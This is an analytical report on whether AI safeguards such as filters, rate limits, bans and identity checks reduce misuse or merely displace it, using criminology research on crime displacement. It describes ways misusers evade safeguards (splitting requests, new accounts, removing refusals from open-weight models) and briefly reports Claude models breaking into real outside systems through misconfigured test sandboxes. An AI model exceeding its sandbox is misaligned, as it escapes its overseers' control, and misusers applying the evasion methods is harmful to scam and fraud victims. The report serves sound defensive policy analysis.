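# Do external safeguards against AI misuse reduce harm or move it elsewhere?

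## What are external safeguards, and what does it mean to displace harm?

External safeguards are controls that an AI company places around a model to keep people from using it for harm. A company may limit how many requests users can send, screen what they ask for, verify their identities or close their accounts. These controls can keep someone from using one model, but they may or may not reduce harm, because that person can often cause it another way. Criminologists have long seen the same problem with locks, cameras and police patrols, and they call it displacement when such measures shift crime instead of preventing it.

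Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write love letters to strangers, whom he later asks for money, and the company bans his account. He can quit, open another account under another name, or download a model and run it on his own computer, where no company can ban him. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a similar real case, a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely based in Cambodia, whose users kept up fake romances, sold bogus investments and posed as police to collect invented fines. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared what it knew with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return. It did not report what the scammers did next. Some of them may have been trafficking victims working off debts under guard, in which case their bosses decided whether they quit or carried on.

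### Controls around the model and refusals inside it

A misuser is any person or group that uses an AI model to do harm. AI companies can hinder misusers in two ways. The first is to train the model to decline harmful requests, a behaviour called refusal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such safeguards as "baked into" the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. The second is to use what the report calls "external safeguards", which monitor and control a system while people are using it.

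When the concern is misuse, it helps to define external safeguards a little more broadly, so that they include controls on who can use a system. They then include rate limits (caps on use over a given time), filters on requests and answers, and sandboxes, which restrict what a model can do to the outside world. They also include account bans, identity checks and access tiers, which give vetted users capabilities or looser limits that the public does not get. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, separates safeguards that keep a person out of a system from those that stop someone with access from making it behave harmfully. People probably respond to the two kinds differently. A fraudster blocked by a filter still has a working account and a reason to reword his request, while one who is banned has a reason to find another account or another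 company.

External safeguards do little once a user has downloaded the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. After release, its developer can no longer see who uses it, control access to it or take it back. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, safeguards on the system and on access become "largely infeasible" once the parameters are public, and users can train away the model's refusals. However, Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and some expertise to run.

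What a misuser loses when he is blocked from a model depends on what he used it for. The model's uplift is the extra ability to do harm that it gives him over what he could manage without it. A substitute is another model, tool or route that is good enough for his purpose, and some purposes have many substitutes. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as lawyers and offered to recover fraud victims' lost money. Its members used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets, which plenty of other software can also do.

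### Six ways for harm to move

External safeguards are a form of situational crime prevention, which changes the setting so that offending takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. A steering lock, for example, makes a car harder to steal without reforming the thief. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd (1994) describe the standing objection that thwarted offenders will turn to something else. This objection rests on an older view of crime, in which motives determine how much crime there is and the setting affects only where and how it happens. If that view were right, barriers would displace crime without reducing it.

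Displacement happens when a barrier moves offending elsewhere. Clarke and Weisburd credit the criminologist Thomas Reppetto with first describing five forms of it in the 1970s. Later writers often add a sixth, in which one offender replaces another. The examples below are illustrations.

| What changes | Burglary | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A burglar leaves a street with new patrols and works the next one | A scammer banned by one company takes his work to another company's model |
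| Time | He waits until the patrol goes home | A user who hits a daily limit spreads his requests over a week |
| Target | He leaves houses alone and breaks into shops | A fraudster whose fake bank messages keep hitting a filter poses as a charity and goes after its donors |
| Method | He finds the back door reinforced and forces a window | A hacker splits a blocked request into several that each look harmless |
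| Crime type | He gives up burglary and steals bicycles | A user who cannot get help with malicious software starts a romance scam |
| Offender | Police arrest him, and another burglar takes over the street | A company bans one gang, and a rival gang moves in on the same victims |

Studies have reported much of what the burglary column describes. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reviewed studies of deterrence published up to March 2021. In one study, after residents marked their property, burglars stole less from homes and more from businesses. In another, thefts of vehicles and bicycles rose after a scheme fitted devices to prevent burglary, and so did robbery. Two studies of measures such as stronger doors found that burglars changed their methods. The review's example of a change of offender comes from drug trafficking. When the port of Rotterdam tightened its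 security, cocaine traffickers began to rely on port employees, who could supply access cards or get a shipment past the checks. CREST warns that many such studies are not designed in a way that can show the measure caused the change.

The AI column needs care for a similar reason. A move counts as displacement only if the barrier caused it. OpenAI says it routinely sees scammers switch between types of scam or run several at once, but that is how they normally operate, and a gang that always ran three schemes has not been displaced when it drops one. An earlier OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after being disrupted and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Its return looks like a way around a barrier, but it may have used several models simply to divide up the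 work.

The categories also overlap. A banned user who downloads an open-weight model has changed place if providers count as places, and method if tools count as methods. The label matters little as long as he is counted only once. The offender row raises a more serious problem. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* prefers the term "replacement" when new offenders take over from old ones, and keeps "displacement" for changes that offenders make to continue offending themselves. The distinction is sound, but a victim loses the same money to a new gang as to the old one, so any total of harm has to include both.

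Protective measures can also reduce offending beyond the places or targets they protect, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Clarke and Weisburd distinguish two ways this happens. The first is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate the risk. A bus company in the north of England put working cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummies on another three, and vandalism dropped sharply across the whole fleet because the children on board did not know which buses had working cameras. The second is discouragement, in which the effort no longer seems worth the reward. On one British housing estate, officials replaced coin-fed gas and electricity meters, a favourite target of burglars, but only in homes that had already been burgled. Burglary fell across the whole estate, where burglars could no longer count on finding coins in any given home.

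Something similar could happen with AI. Caller-ID is perhaps the closest precedent, since a person making an obscene call can't tell whether the phone he is calling displays his number. Clarke and Weisburd cite an early study from New Jersey in which annoying calls fell by about 20% when only 1 or 2% of customers had the device. Someone misusing AI likewise can't tell which of his requests a company reads. We can only guess whether that deters many people until somebody measures it.

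### Better and worse displacement

Displacing harm can still reduce it. Barr and Pease (1990), in *Crime Placement, Displacement, and Deflection*, distinguished benign displacement, to less harmful offending, from malign displacement, to more harmful offending. They preferred the term "deflection" for the whole phenomenon and treated it as a policy tool. A society that cannot abolish a crime may still be able to steer it towards a less damaging pattern, as insurance companies already did for commercial reasons.

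According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement can be benign in several ways. Robbers may turn to petty theft. Crime may spread across many victims instead of repeatedly hitting the same few, or shift away from children and the elderly. A street drug market may move from a residential area to somewhere remote. Total crime may also fall. If a scheme prevents 100 crimes in one area and pushes 50 into the next, 50 fewer people are victims. Displacement is malign when any of these changes happens in reverse.

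One AI case shows how hard it can be to tell which kind has occurred. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister of Japan. The model refused. (A refusal is not an external safeguard, but the same logic applies.) About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, and OpenAI concluded that the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports also mentioned locally run Chinese open-weight models as part of the wider effort. When OpenAI's investigators looked for the results, they found YouTube videos with fewer than ten views each and memes on the art site Pixiv, the most viewed of which had 108 views.

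Nobody knows how far the campaign would have spread with ChatGPT's help, so its poor showing doesn't establish that the detour was benign. The user reported that social media platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, which may explain the poor showing better than any loss of writing quality. OpenAI learned of the detour because the user came back and described it, which most people who leave don't do.

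Malign displacement could occur when a fraudster leaves a monitored service for an open-weight model with its refusals removed. The people who were watching him can no longer see his requests, so he can ask for things he would not have dared to type before. No company can warn its peers about him the way OpenAI warned its peers about the Cambodian network. Whether he does more harm depends on how good his new model is and on what he wanted in the first place.

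### Counting net harm

Net harm is all the harm people do after a safeguard takes effect, including harm by other routes. It can differ a good deal from the harm a company sees. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that 100 misusers use one company's model and each does 10 units of harm a year, for a total of 1,000. The company then adds a safeguard. Fifty misusers give up. Twenty get past the safeguard and carry on as before, doing 200 units of harm. The other 30 move to a weaker model run by someone else, where each does only 6 units, or 180 in total. Total harm falls by 62%, to 380 units. But if the company counts only the 200 units that still pass through its own model, it would measure a fall of 80%.

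The safeguard would achieve nothing if total harm returned to 1,000 units. The 20 people who got past it still do 200, so the 30 who moved elsewhere would have to do the other 800. That is about 27 units each, nearly three times what they did before the safeguard blocked them.

The same sum works for other numbers. Let *b* be the share of misusers who get past the safeguard, *m* the share who move, and *r* the harm a mover does afterwards as a multiple of what he did before. Then:

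- Net harm falls by 1 − *b* − *mr*, here 1 − 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.62.
- The company sees a fall of 1 − *b*, here 0.8.
- The gain vanishes when *r* reaches (1 − *b*)/*m*, here 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7.

If all 80 blocked misusers moved to a substitute, the safeguard would not reduce harm once *r* reached 1, meaning the substitute was as useful to them as the original. With the weaker model in the example, harm would still fall by 32%. A safeguard can therefore do some good even when everyone it blocks goes elsewhere, as long as the substitute is less useful to them.

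Small-time fraudsters may seem unlikely to average 27 units of harm each, but one person who commits a grave enough crime can cancel the whole gain. If 29 movers do 6 units each, the thirtieth would have to do 626. The example also leaves out newcomers who replace those who quit, and people who never start because they have heard about the bans.

Whether a real safeguard is worth having depends on how many people move when it blocks them, how much harm they do afterwards, and how much it burdens legitimate users. The formula includes only the first two. Bengio and colleagues note that cutting off suspicious users can hinder useful safety research, that filters need extra computing power, and that a sandboxed system cannot do some of the jobs people want done. These burdens are small for each person but fall on many people. If 10,000 honest users shared the model in the example, and if their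 burden could be measured on the same scale as the harm, which is doubtful, the 620 units of harm avoided would come to 0.062 units per user. A safeguard that burdened them by more than that on average would do more damage than it prevented.

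## How do safeguards around a model differ from refusals inside it?

A refusal can look just like an external safeguard to the user it stops, but it is based on only one conversation, and the user can ask the model something else a moment later. A company that monitors the user's account can consider months of requests together, and if it closes the account, the user loses everything they were using it for. This difference affects how many misusers give up and how many have a reason to go elsewhere.

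### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it broad abilities but no habit of declining requests. Developers add that habit in further training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two kinds of data they can use. Demonstrations pair harmful requests with answers that decline them, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Comparisons show two answers to the same request, with the harmless one labelled as better, and the model learns to favour harmless answers.

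As Shah and colleagues point out, a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless. Developers therefore also train the model on ordinary requests with helpful answers, so that it learns to tell them from harmful ones. The model still sometimes errs towards caution, which is the main drawback of refusals for honest users. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, says that over-cautious models turn down legitimate requests such as medical questions.

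A model decides whether to refuse a request based on the request itself and the conversation around it. It ordinarily can't tell whether the user sent forty similar requests last week or works in a vaccine laboratory. To change what the model refuses after release, the developer must either retrain and replace it or add an instruction to the text it reads before each conversation. Adding an instruction usually works less well.

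### Filters on requests and replies

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads what passes between the user and the main model. It can stop a request before the main model answers, or cut off a reply while the main model is still writing it. The provider can update the filter without changing the main model.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote out which content to permit and which to forbid, generated artificial examples of both, and trained filters on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

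That version had one filter for requests and another for replies, and neither checked the whole exchange. The meaning of a reply can depend on the request, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried a filter that checks both together. It was harder to defeat but used about 50% more computation than the earlier pair. They then put a filter that needed less computation in front of it, which checked every exchange and passed on only about a tenth. This first filter could be oversensitive because flagged exchanges got a second check instead of an immediate refusal. In the final design, the first filter reuses calculations the main model has already made, so it adds almost no computation.

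When Cunningham and colleagues ran this system alongside real traffic, it flagged one exchange in 2,000 and used about a fortieth of the computation of their single filter. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it, and none found a method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions in the test.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) called the conflict between stopping harmful use and preserving legitimate use the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", and asked researchers to measure it for filters. Anthropic's figures measure this tradeoff for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a narrow subject that few honest users ask about in detail. Cybersecurity is harder, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

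Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity tasks or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Anthropic later reported fewer false alarms with Fable 5.1 but said the filters would still block some harmless or borderline work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the arrangement, arguing that users might be moved to the weaker model 5% of the time, but without the filters they would have had it all of the time. His argument holds if Anthropic would never have released the stronger model unfiltered. Even then, a cybersecurity defender whose whole job falls within the 5% would benefit little from the stronger model.

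Passing a request to a weaker model also displaces misuse, but to a substitute that the provider chooses. The misuser gets less help, and the provider can still see what he asks for. Shah and colleagues note that a developer could learn about harmful use this way, as long as the weaker model cannot itself enable large-scale harm and the misuser doesn't react to the switch.

### Rate limits and sandboxes

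A rate limit caps how many requests a user can send, regardless of their content. It works best against misuse that depends on volume, such as sending thousands of personalised scam messages, and does almost nothing to stop someone who needs a single answer. The provider can change the limit at any time or set different limits for different users. The limit also hinders legitimate heavy users, such as a shop translating its whole catalogue or a researcher running thousands of tests. Whether it stops a determined misuser depends largely on how easily that person can get more accounts.

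Sandboxes apply to agents, AI systems that take actions such as running code, browsing the web or editing files. A sandbox controls what an agent can reach, whatever its user asks for. The Frontier Model Forum lists limits on network access, limits on which files an agent can open or change, and a ban on outside tools for risky operations. Providers can also require a person's approval before an agent runs code, or restrict how long it works unattended. They can loosen or tighten these controls after release. The controls also make agents less useful to honest users, since an agent with no internet access can't book a train, and one that stops for approval every few minutes saves little time.

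These controls exist largely to contain an agent's own errors or unwanted behaviour, and they help less against misuse. What they can do depends on where the agent acts:

- **On the provider's computers.** The sandbox can keep a misuser from using the agent to reach a stranger's network from there.
- **On the user's computer, with the model still at the provider.** The user decides what the agent can touch. The provider can still filter and monitor the requests that reach its model.
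- **Entirely on the user's computer.** The provider's sandbox does nothing, because no part of the work passes through it.

Sandboxes can also fail when the provider itself runs them. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that misconfigured test environments had let Claude models break into real outside systems.

### Monitoring and bans

Monitoring can draw on more than one conversation. Shah and colleagues list the user's past conversations, other users' past conversations and background information about the user among the possible inputs. A user's history can change what a request means. A question about how banks word security alerts is unremarkable, unless the same account asked for two hundred versions of a fake alert the day before. A provider can also review stored conversations when it learns of a new kind of misuse, and act on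 requests it let through at the time.

Safeguards around a model can respond more severely as evidence of misuse accumulates. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose filters block harmful requests and log each one. The developer temporarily suspends the account of a user who keeps making suspicious requests. If the user persists, the developer issues a warning and then a ban. In the most serious cases, a staff member reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

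A ban can reduce misuse even if the model and its filters get no better at spotting it. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. If the provider closed the account after three failures, the attacker would have only three attempts, and his overall chance would fall from 50% to about 19%. Real attackers learn as they go, so their first three attempts are probably even less likely to succeed than this estimate implies. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is for the attacker to return, and the whole gain disappears if he can open a new account at once.

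Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the effort needed to get around safeguards in hours. Testers try to get harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long they take. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds a penalty to their time, but lets them continue because a real ban would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. The penalty is based on how long a separate team needed to regain access. If a tester worked for 30 hours and earned two bans, and each ban added 15 hours, their total would be 60 hours. The developer then compares such totals with an estimate of how long amateurs would try before giving up.

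This method estimates how readily people give up, while many tests of safeguards check only whether an expert can get through. Its weakest part is this estimate, which relies on expert judgement. It also counts a ban only as lost time, so it leaves out any fear of the police.

Monitoring reduces honest users' privacy, because providers have to keep records of conversations and staff may read some of them. Mistakes in monitoring also harm users more than mistaken refusals do. A user can rephrase a request that a model wrongly refuses, but may lose a tool he works with every day if a company wrongly closes his account.

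### Identity checks and access tiers

An identity check establishes who is asking but doesn't by itself restrict what they ask. It mainly strengthens other safeguards, since banned users will find it harder to return if they have to prove who they are. Shah and colleagues take as their model banks, which ask for official identification, check names against lists of known or suspected terrorists, and look more closely at riskier customers. An AI company could do the same for people who want its most dangerous capabilities, and could also examine their past requests.

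Access tiers use the results of such checks to decide what each person gets. Shah and colleagues describe two designs. A provider can give the public a version of the model without the dangerous capability, and offer the full version only to people it has vetted. Or it can offer everyone the full version and require permission only when somebody tries to use the dangerous capability. The second design spares most users the check, but it depends on the provider recognising dangerous requests when they arrive.

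In 2026 Anthropic offered one model with two levels of safeguards. The public got Fable 5, while a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, which has the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic can grant or withdraw access to either version at any time after release.

Honest users have to fill out paperwork, wait, and give up personal information. This is probably hardest on people without an institution to vouch for them, such as independent researchers. Looser safeguards for one tier of users also give people who want to misuse the model a reason to target those users. The Frontier Model Forum suggests requiring users in that tier to follow good security practices, and monitoring them more closely unless their work is too sensitive for that.

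### The five aims of situational prevention

In 2003, the criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke published a chart that sorts 25 techniques of situational crime prevention under five aims, according to Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher*. The crime-prevention examples below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, and the last column applies the same aims to AI.

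| Aim | Examples from ordinary crime | Counterparts in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Raise effort | Entry phones; electronic tags on goods in shops | Refusals, filters, rate limits, identity checks, and the time a ban costs |
| Raise risk | Taxi driver IDs; burglar alarms | Identity checks, monitoring of accounts, reports to the police |
| Cut rewards | Ink tags that spoil stolen clothes | Switching to a weaker model; sandboxes that keep an agent from its target |
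| Reduce provocations | Efficient queues; keeping details of criminal methods out of the news | Fewer false alarms; keeping quiet about methods that have beaten a safeguard |
| Remove excuses | Posted rules; easy library checkout | Clear terms of use, warnings before bans, access tiers for legitimate research |

Most of the safeguards increase the effort that misuse takes, and several serve more than one aim. They fit the aim of reducing provocation least well, since hardly anyone commits fraud because a chatbot was unhelpful. Removing excuses probably matters most in borderline cases. For example, a security researcher who can apply for proper access has less reason to tell himself that he must break the rules to do his job.

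Refusals and external safeguards differ most in the risk they create for the user. A user whom a model refuses faces no further consequence unless somebody is keeping a record. This matters because offenders seem to care a good deal about being caught. The College of Policing's *What stops people offending?* cites an analysis of 40 studies by Pratt and others that supported the idea that the certainty of being caught deters people, whatever the punishment. One reason, given in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40*, is that offenders can do a lot to avoid capture by being careful but little about their punishment once caught.

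AI companies should be cautious about applying this finding to their own safeguards. Losing an anonymous account is far less serious than being arrested, and a misuser may accept it as a routine setback. Monitoring creates a risk closer to the one in those studies when the provider knows who the misuser is and may tell the police.

The mapping also helps predict how misusers will respond. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019), which applied the five aims to computer crime, distinguishes displacement from "adaptation", in which offenders learn of a measure and change their technique to commit the same crime. Misusers are likely to adapt to filters, so a provider can respond by updating them often, as the hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe does every 24 hours. Bans tend to cause displacement, and the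 outcome then depends on what other companies offer, which the provider doesn't control.

### What remains after a download

Someone who downloads an open-weight model's parameters, also called its weights, gets the model's refusals but not the provider's external safeguards. If they run the model themselves to misuse it, the provider's rate limits don't apply, and they can use it as fast as their machine allows.

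A user can train away a model's refusals, which may take as few as several dozen harmful examples, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Refusals still have some value because many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them, as Bengio and colleagues observed in 2026. Websites that host models can also make casual misuse harder by taking down versions that people have altered for harmful purposes.

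A business that runs an open-weight model for its customers can restore some external safeguards. It can filter customers' requests, limit their use and close their accounts, just as the original developer could. But these safeguards depend on whether the person running the model wants them, and someone who runs it himself in order to misuse it has no reason to add them.

Developers who publish weights can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This method is neither a refusal nor an external safeguard. Bengio and colleagues say in their 2026 report that it can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

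Theft of a model's weights would have much the same effect as their publication, because a provider's external safeguards protect a model only as long as its weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025.

### The case for refusals

Refusals have advantages over external safeguards. A model can refuse a request without the provider identifying the user, storing the conversation or letting an employee read it. Refusals also don't require a second model to check the first. Some customers handle classified or other sensitive information and can't accept detailed monitoring, but the model they use can still refuse harmful requests.

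Refusals also work in every product that other companies build on the model. A small firm that sells a homework helper may have nobody to investigate abuse, yet its product will still decline to explain how to make a bomb. The model's developer may see only the firm's account, which serves thousands of pupils, and banning it because one person misused the product would cut off all of them.

Compared with a ban, a refusal also gives a misuser less reason to move to another service, perhaps an unmonitored one. Some people who asked on impulse may drop the idea. If someone keeps trying, the provider can count the refused requests and decide whether to close the account, report the user or keep monitoring.

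## How often does crime move when it is blocked?

Someone banned from one AI service may look for another, or may not bother. Criminologists have studied for decades whether burglars, thieves and drug dealers go elsewhere when they are blocked. In most of the places they checked, crime did not visibly move, and when it did, the amount that moved was usually smaller than the amount prevented. However, most of these studies checked only the next few streets, and a large experiment in Bogotá has cast doubt on some of the more optimistic conclusions.

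### Counting the cases

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Some evaluations checked for displacement more than once, for example by counting burglaries in the surrounding streets and then looking for a rise in other kinds of theft. This gave 574 observations in total. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

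The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, in *The Evidence on Displacement*, breaks down 572 of these observations by type:

| What could change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Crime type | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

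Displacement and diffusion look equally common overall only because of the first row. In the other four rows combined, Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 84 of 300 observations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). Most of the evidence that benefits spread is therefore about nearby streets.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating these percentages as a general guide. Two reviewers independently read each evaluation and recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a lenient standard. Many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to support a confident conclusion, and most did not allow a comparison between the crime that moved and the crime prevented. In the thirteen that did, less crime moved, on average, than was prevented.

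CREST's review of deterrence studies seems to tell a gloomier story. Of the 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 found some, which is 55%. This doesn't conflict with the 26%, because CREST counted studies while Guerette and Bowers counted observations. A study that makes five checks has found displacement if any one of them turns it up. Suppose that 20 studies make five checks each, and that 26 of the 100 checks find displacement. If those 26 all come from 11 of the studies, then 26% of the observations and 55% of the studies show displacement. (The two reviews also cover different sets of studies, so their figures needn't fit together exactly.)

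Both percentages count studies, not the amount of crime that moved, so a study that found three extra burglaries around the corner counts the same as one that found three hundred. Two older reviews, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing summarises, suggest that some displacement is common but a large amount is rare. Hesseling's 1994 review of 55 studies found that 40% reported no displacement, so about 60% reported at least a little, close to CREST's figure. Eck's 1993 review of 33 studies found a substantial amount in only three.

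CREST reports that 30 of the 33 studies that looked for diffusion found it. Benefits probably spread less often than that. Fewer than half as many studies looked for diffusion as for displacement, and researchers may be more likely to look for it, or to write about it, when they can already see that nearby crime has fallen.

### Measuring how much moves

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, introduced a measure called the weighted displacement quotient. It compares crime in three areas before and after a measure takes effect: the treated area *A*, a neighbouring area *B* to which crime might move, and a control area *C*, which indicates how crime was changing anyway. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing Redevelopment Sites*,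 gives the formula, in which 0 means before and 1 means after:

WDQ = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) ÷ (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

The first bracket is the change in the neighbouring area relative to the control area. The second is the change in the treated area relative to the control area, which measures how well the scheme worked.

Suppose yearly crime falls from 100 to 60 in the treated area and rises from 200 to 210 in the neighbouring area. The control area has 1,000 crimes in both years.

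- The neighbouring area goes from 0.20 of the control area's crime to 0.21, a change of +0.01.
- The treated area goes from 0.10 to 0.06, a change of −0.04.
- The quotient is 0.01 ÷ −0.04, or −0.25.

The treated area has 40 fewer crimes and its neighbour has 10 more, so the increase next door offsets a quarter of the reduction and the quotient is −0.25. At −1 the increase would offset the whole reduction, and below −1 the scheme would have made matters worse overall. Positive values indicate diffusion, meaning that the neighbouring area improved too. At +0.5 it improved half as much as the treated area, and above +1 it improved more.

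The control area can change the answer completely. Suppose the treated and neighbouring areas have the same figures as before, but crime in the control area falls from 1,000 to 900. Given that 10% fall, we would have expected 90 crimes in the treated area and 180 next door without the scheme. The scheme therefore prevented only 30 crimes in the treated area, while the neighbouring area had 30 more than expected. The quotient is −1, which means no net reduction, but a researcher without a control area would have reported a success.

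The quotient is unreliable when the scheme barely worked, because the second bracket is then close to zero and a small chance change in crime next door produces a huge quotient. If crime in the treated area rose relative to the control area, positive and negative values no longer have their usual meanings. Cahill adds that the result is descriptive. It can point to possible displacement, but it can't show that the scheme had blocked the people who committed the extra crimes next door.

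Cahill applied the measure to five public housing redevelopment sites in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., and looked for displacement in two rings around the sites, extending to 1,000 and 2,000 feet. In Washington the quotients consistently indicated diffusion. In Milwaukee they were mixed, and some indicated displacement. But the Washington authorities had relocated the sites' residents across the city, and Cahill had no record of where each of them went, so any crime that moved with them beyond the rings would not have been counted.

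### Combining the studies

Several reviews, mostly of policing, have pooled results from separate studies into a single estimate. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) found 44 studies in which police had concentrated on a small area. Only 16 had usable figures for a treated area, a control area and a "catchment" area (the surroundings crime might move into).

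Crime fell significantly in the treated areas. Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, give the average result as an odds ratio of 1.39, which means about 28% less crime than expected from the change in the control areas. Bowers and colleagues found that crime in the catchment areas also tended to fall, but by too little to rule out chance.

Offenders can travel further than the next street. Telep and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits in large-scale geographic areas*, therefore reviewed studies of measures covering larger areas, such as whole neighbourhoods or cities. They found 43 studies, none of which had assigned areas to treatment at random, and pooled 20. On average, crime fell where the measures applied, and the surrounding areas showed no significant displacement of crime or diffusion of benefits.

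According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an evaluation of New Deal for Communities, a British programme to improve deprived neighbourhoods, covered 383 zones around the places that had received help. The evaluators saw diffusion in 23% of the zones, displacement in 2%, and neither in the other three quarters.

Two more recent reviews also found little evidence of displacement. Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?*, reviewed 17 studies of extra police patrols across areas as large as a precinct or a whole city. Crime fell by 6% or 9%, depending on how it was calculated, though only the larger figure was statistically significant. They found no significant displacement. Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues (2023), in *Police stops to reduce crime*, estimated that stopping pedestrians reduced crime in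 the treated areas by 13%. Their results on displacement were also favourable but came from only four studies, and they hesitated to recommend the tactic because of evidence that it harms the people stopped.

Abt and colleagues examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places and concluded that these measures do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. *Hot spots policing*, the College of Policing's guidance for British police on concentrating officers where crime is highest, likewise states that several studies contradict the fear of displacement.

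This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the reviews draw on the same studies. The 17 reviews that Abt and colleagues examined include those by Bowers and colleagues and by Telep and colleagues. Most of the evidence also concerns police officers, who can arrest people. Abt and colleagues found that policing generally had larger effects than situational prevention, the category that includes external safeguards. A finding of "no significant displacement" may also mean only that a study was too small to detect any.

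### Jersey City

Displacement was a secondary question in most of this research. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) describes a project in Jersey City, New Jersey, that made it the main question. The researchers chose small areas with a lot of street crime. They wanted the surrounding blocks to have enough crime for a decrease to be detectable, but not so much that it would hide any crime that moved in. They drew two rings around each area, one right beside it and one further out, and the police made no extra effort in either.

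On Cornelison Avenue, a centre of street prostitution, two full-time officers patrolled the area, and policewomen posing as prostitutes arrested clients in seven operations. The city also fenced off a particularly troublesome patch of woodland. On Storms Avenue, which had a drug market and a lot of violence, the number of narcotics officers rose from two to nine. Prosecutors fast-tracked the cases of 21 repeat violent offenders and tried to keep them in jail until trial. Twelve trained observers made more than 6,000 visits to individual blocks before, during and after the crackdowns, recording what they saw for 20 minutes each time.

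In the first month, observed prostitution on Cornelison Avenue fell by almost 70%, from three incidents per visit to one. Prostitution also fell in the surrounding blocks, by between 38% and 64% after the researchers allowed for citywide trends, so it had not moved there. Observed drug activity on Storms Avenue fell by 55% in the first month. It fell in the surrounding blocks too, but they had seen so little drug activity to begin with that the change could have been chance.

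The researchers also interviewed 98 people whom police had arrested at the two sites. Only three from the prostitution site and six from the drug site said they had moved their business elsewhere. The others had reasons to stay put, such as the danger of selling drugs on someone else's turf.

Changes of method were more common. Some prostitutes began arranging to meet clients in advance instead of waiting on the street. The observers could see only what happened in public, so they would have counted this as a reduction. Weisburd and colleagues argue that it may still have been an improvement, since it left less disorder on the street and probably less prostitution overall. That is reasonable if street disorder is the harm in question. But an AI company that counts only the misuse it can see would also miss fraud that continues out of its view, and that fraud does just as much damage.

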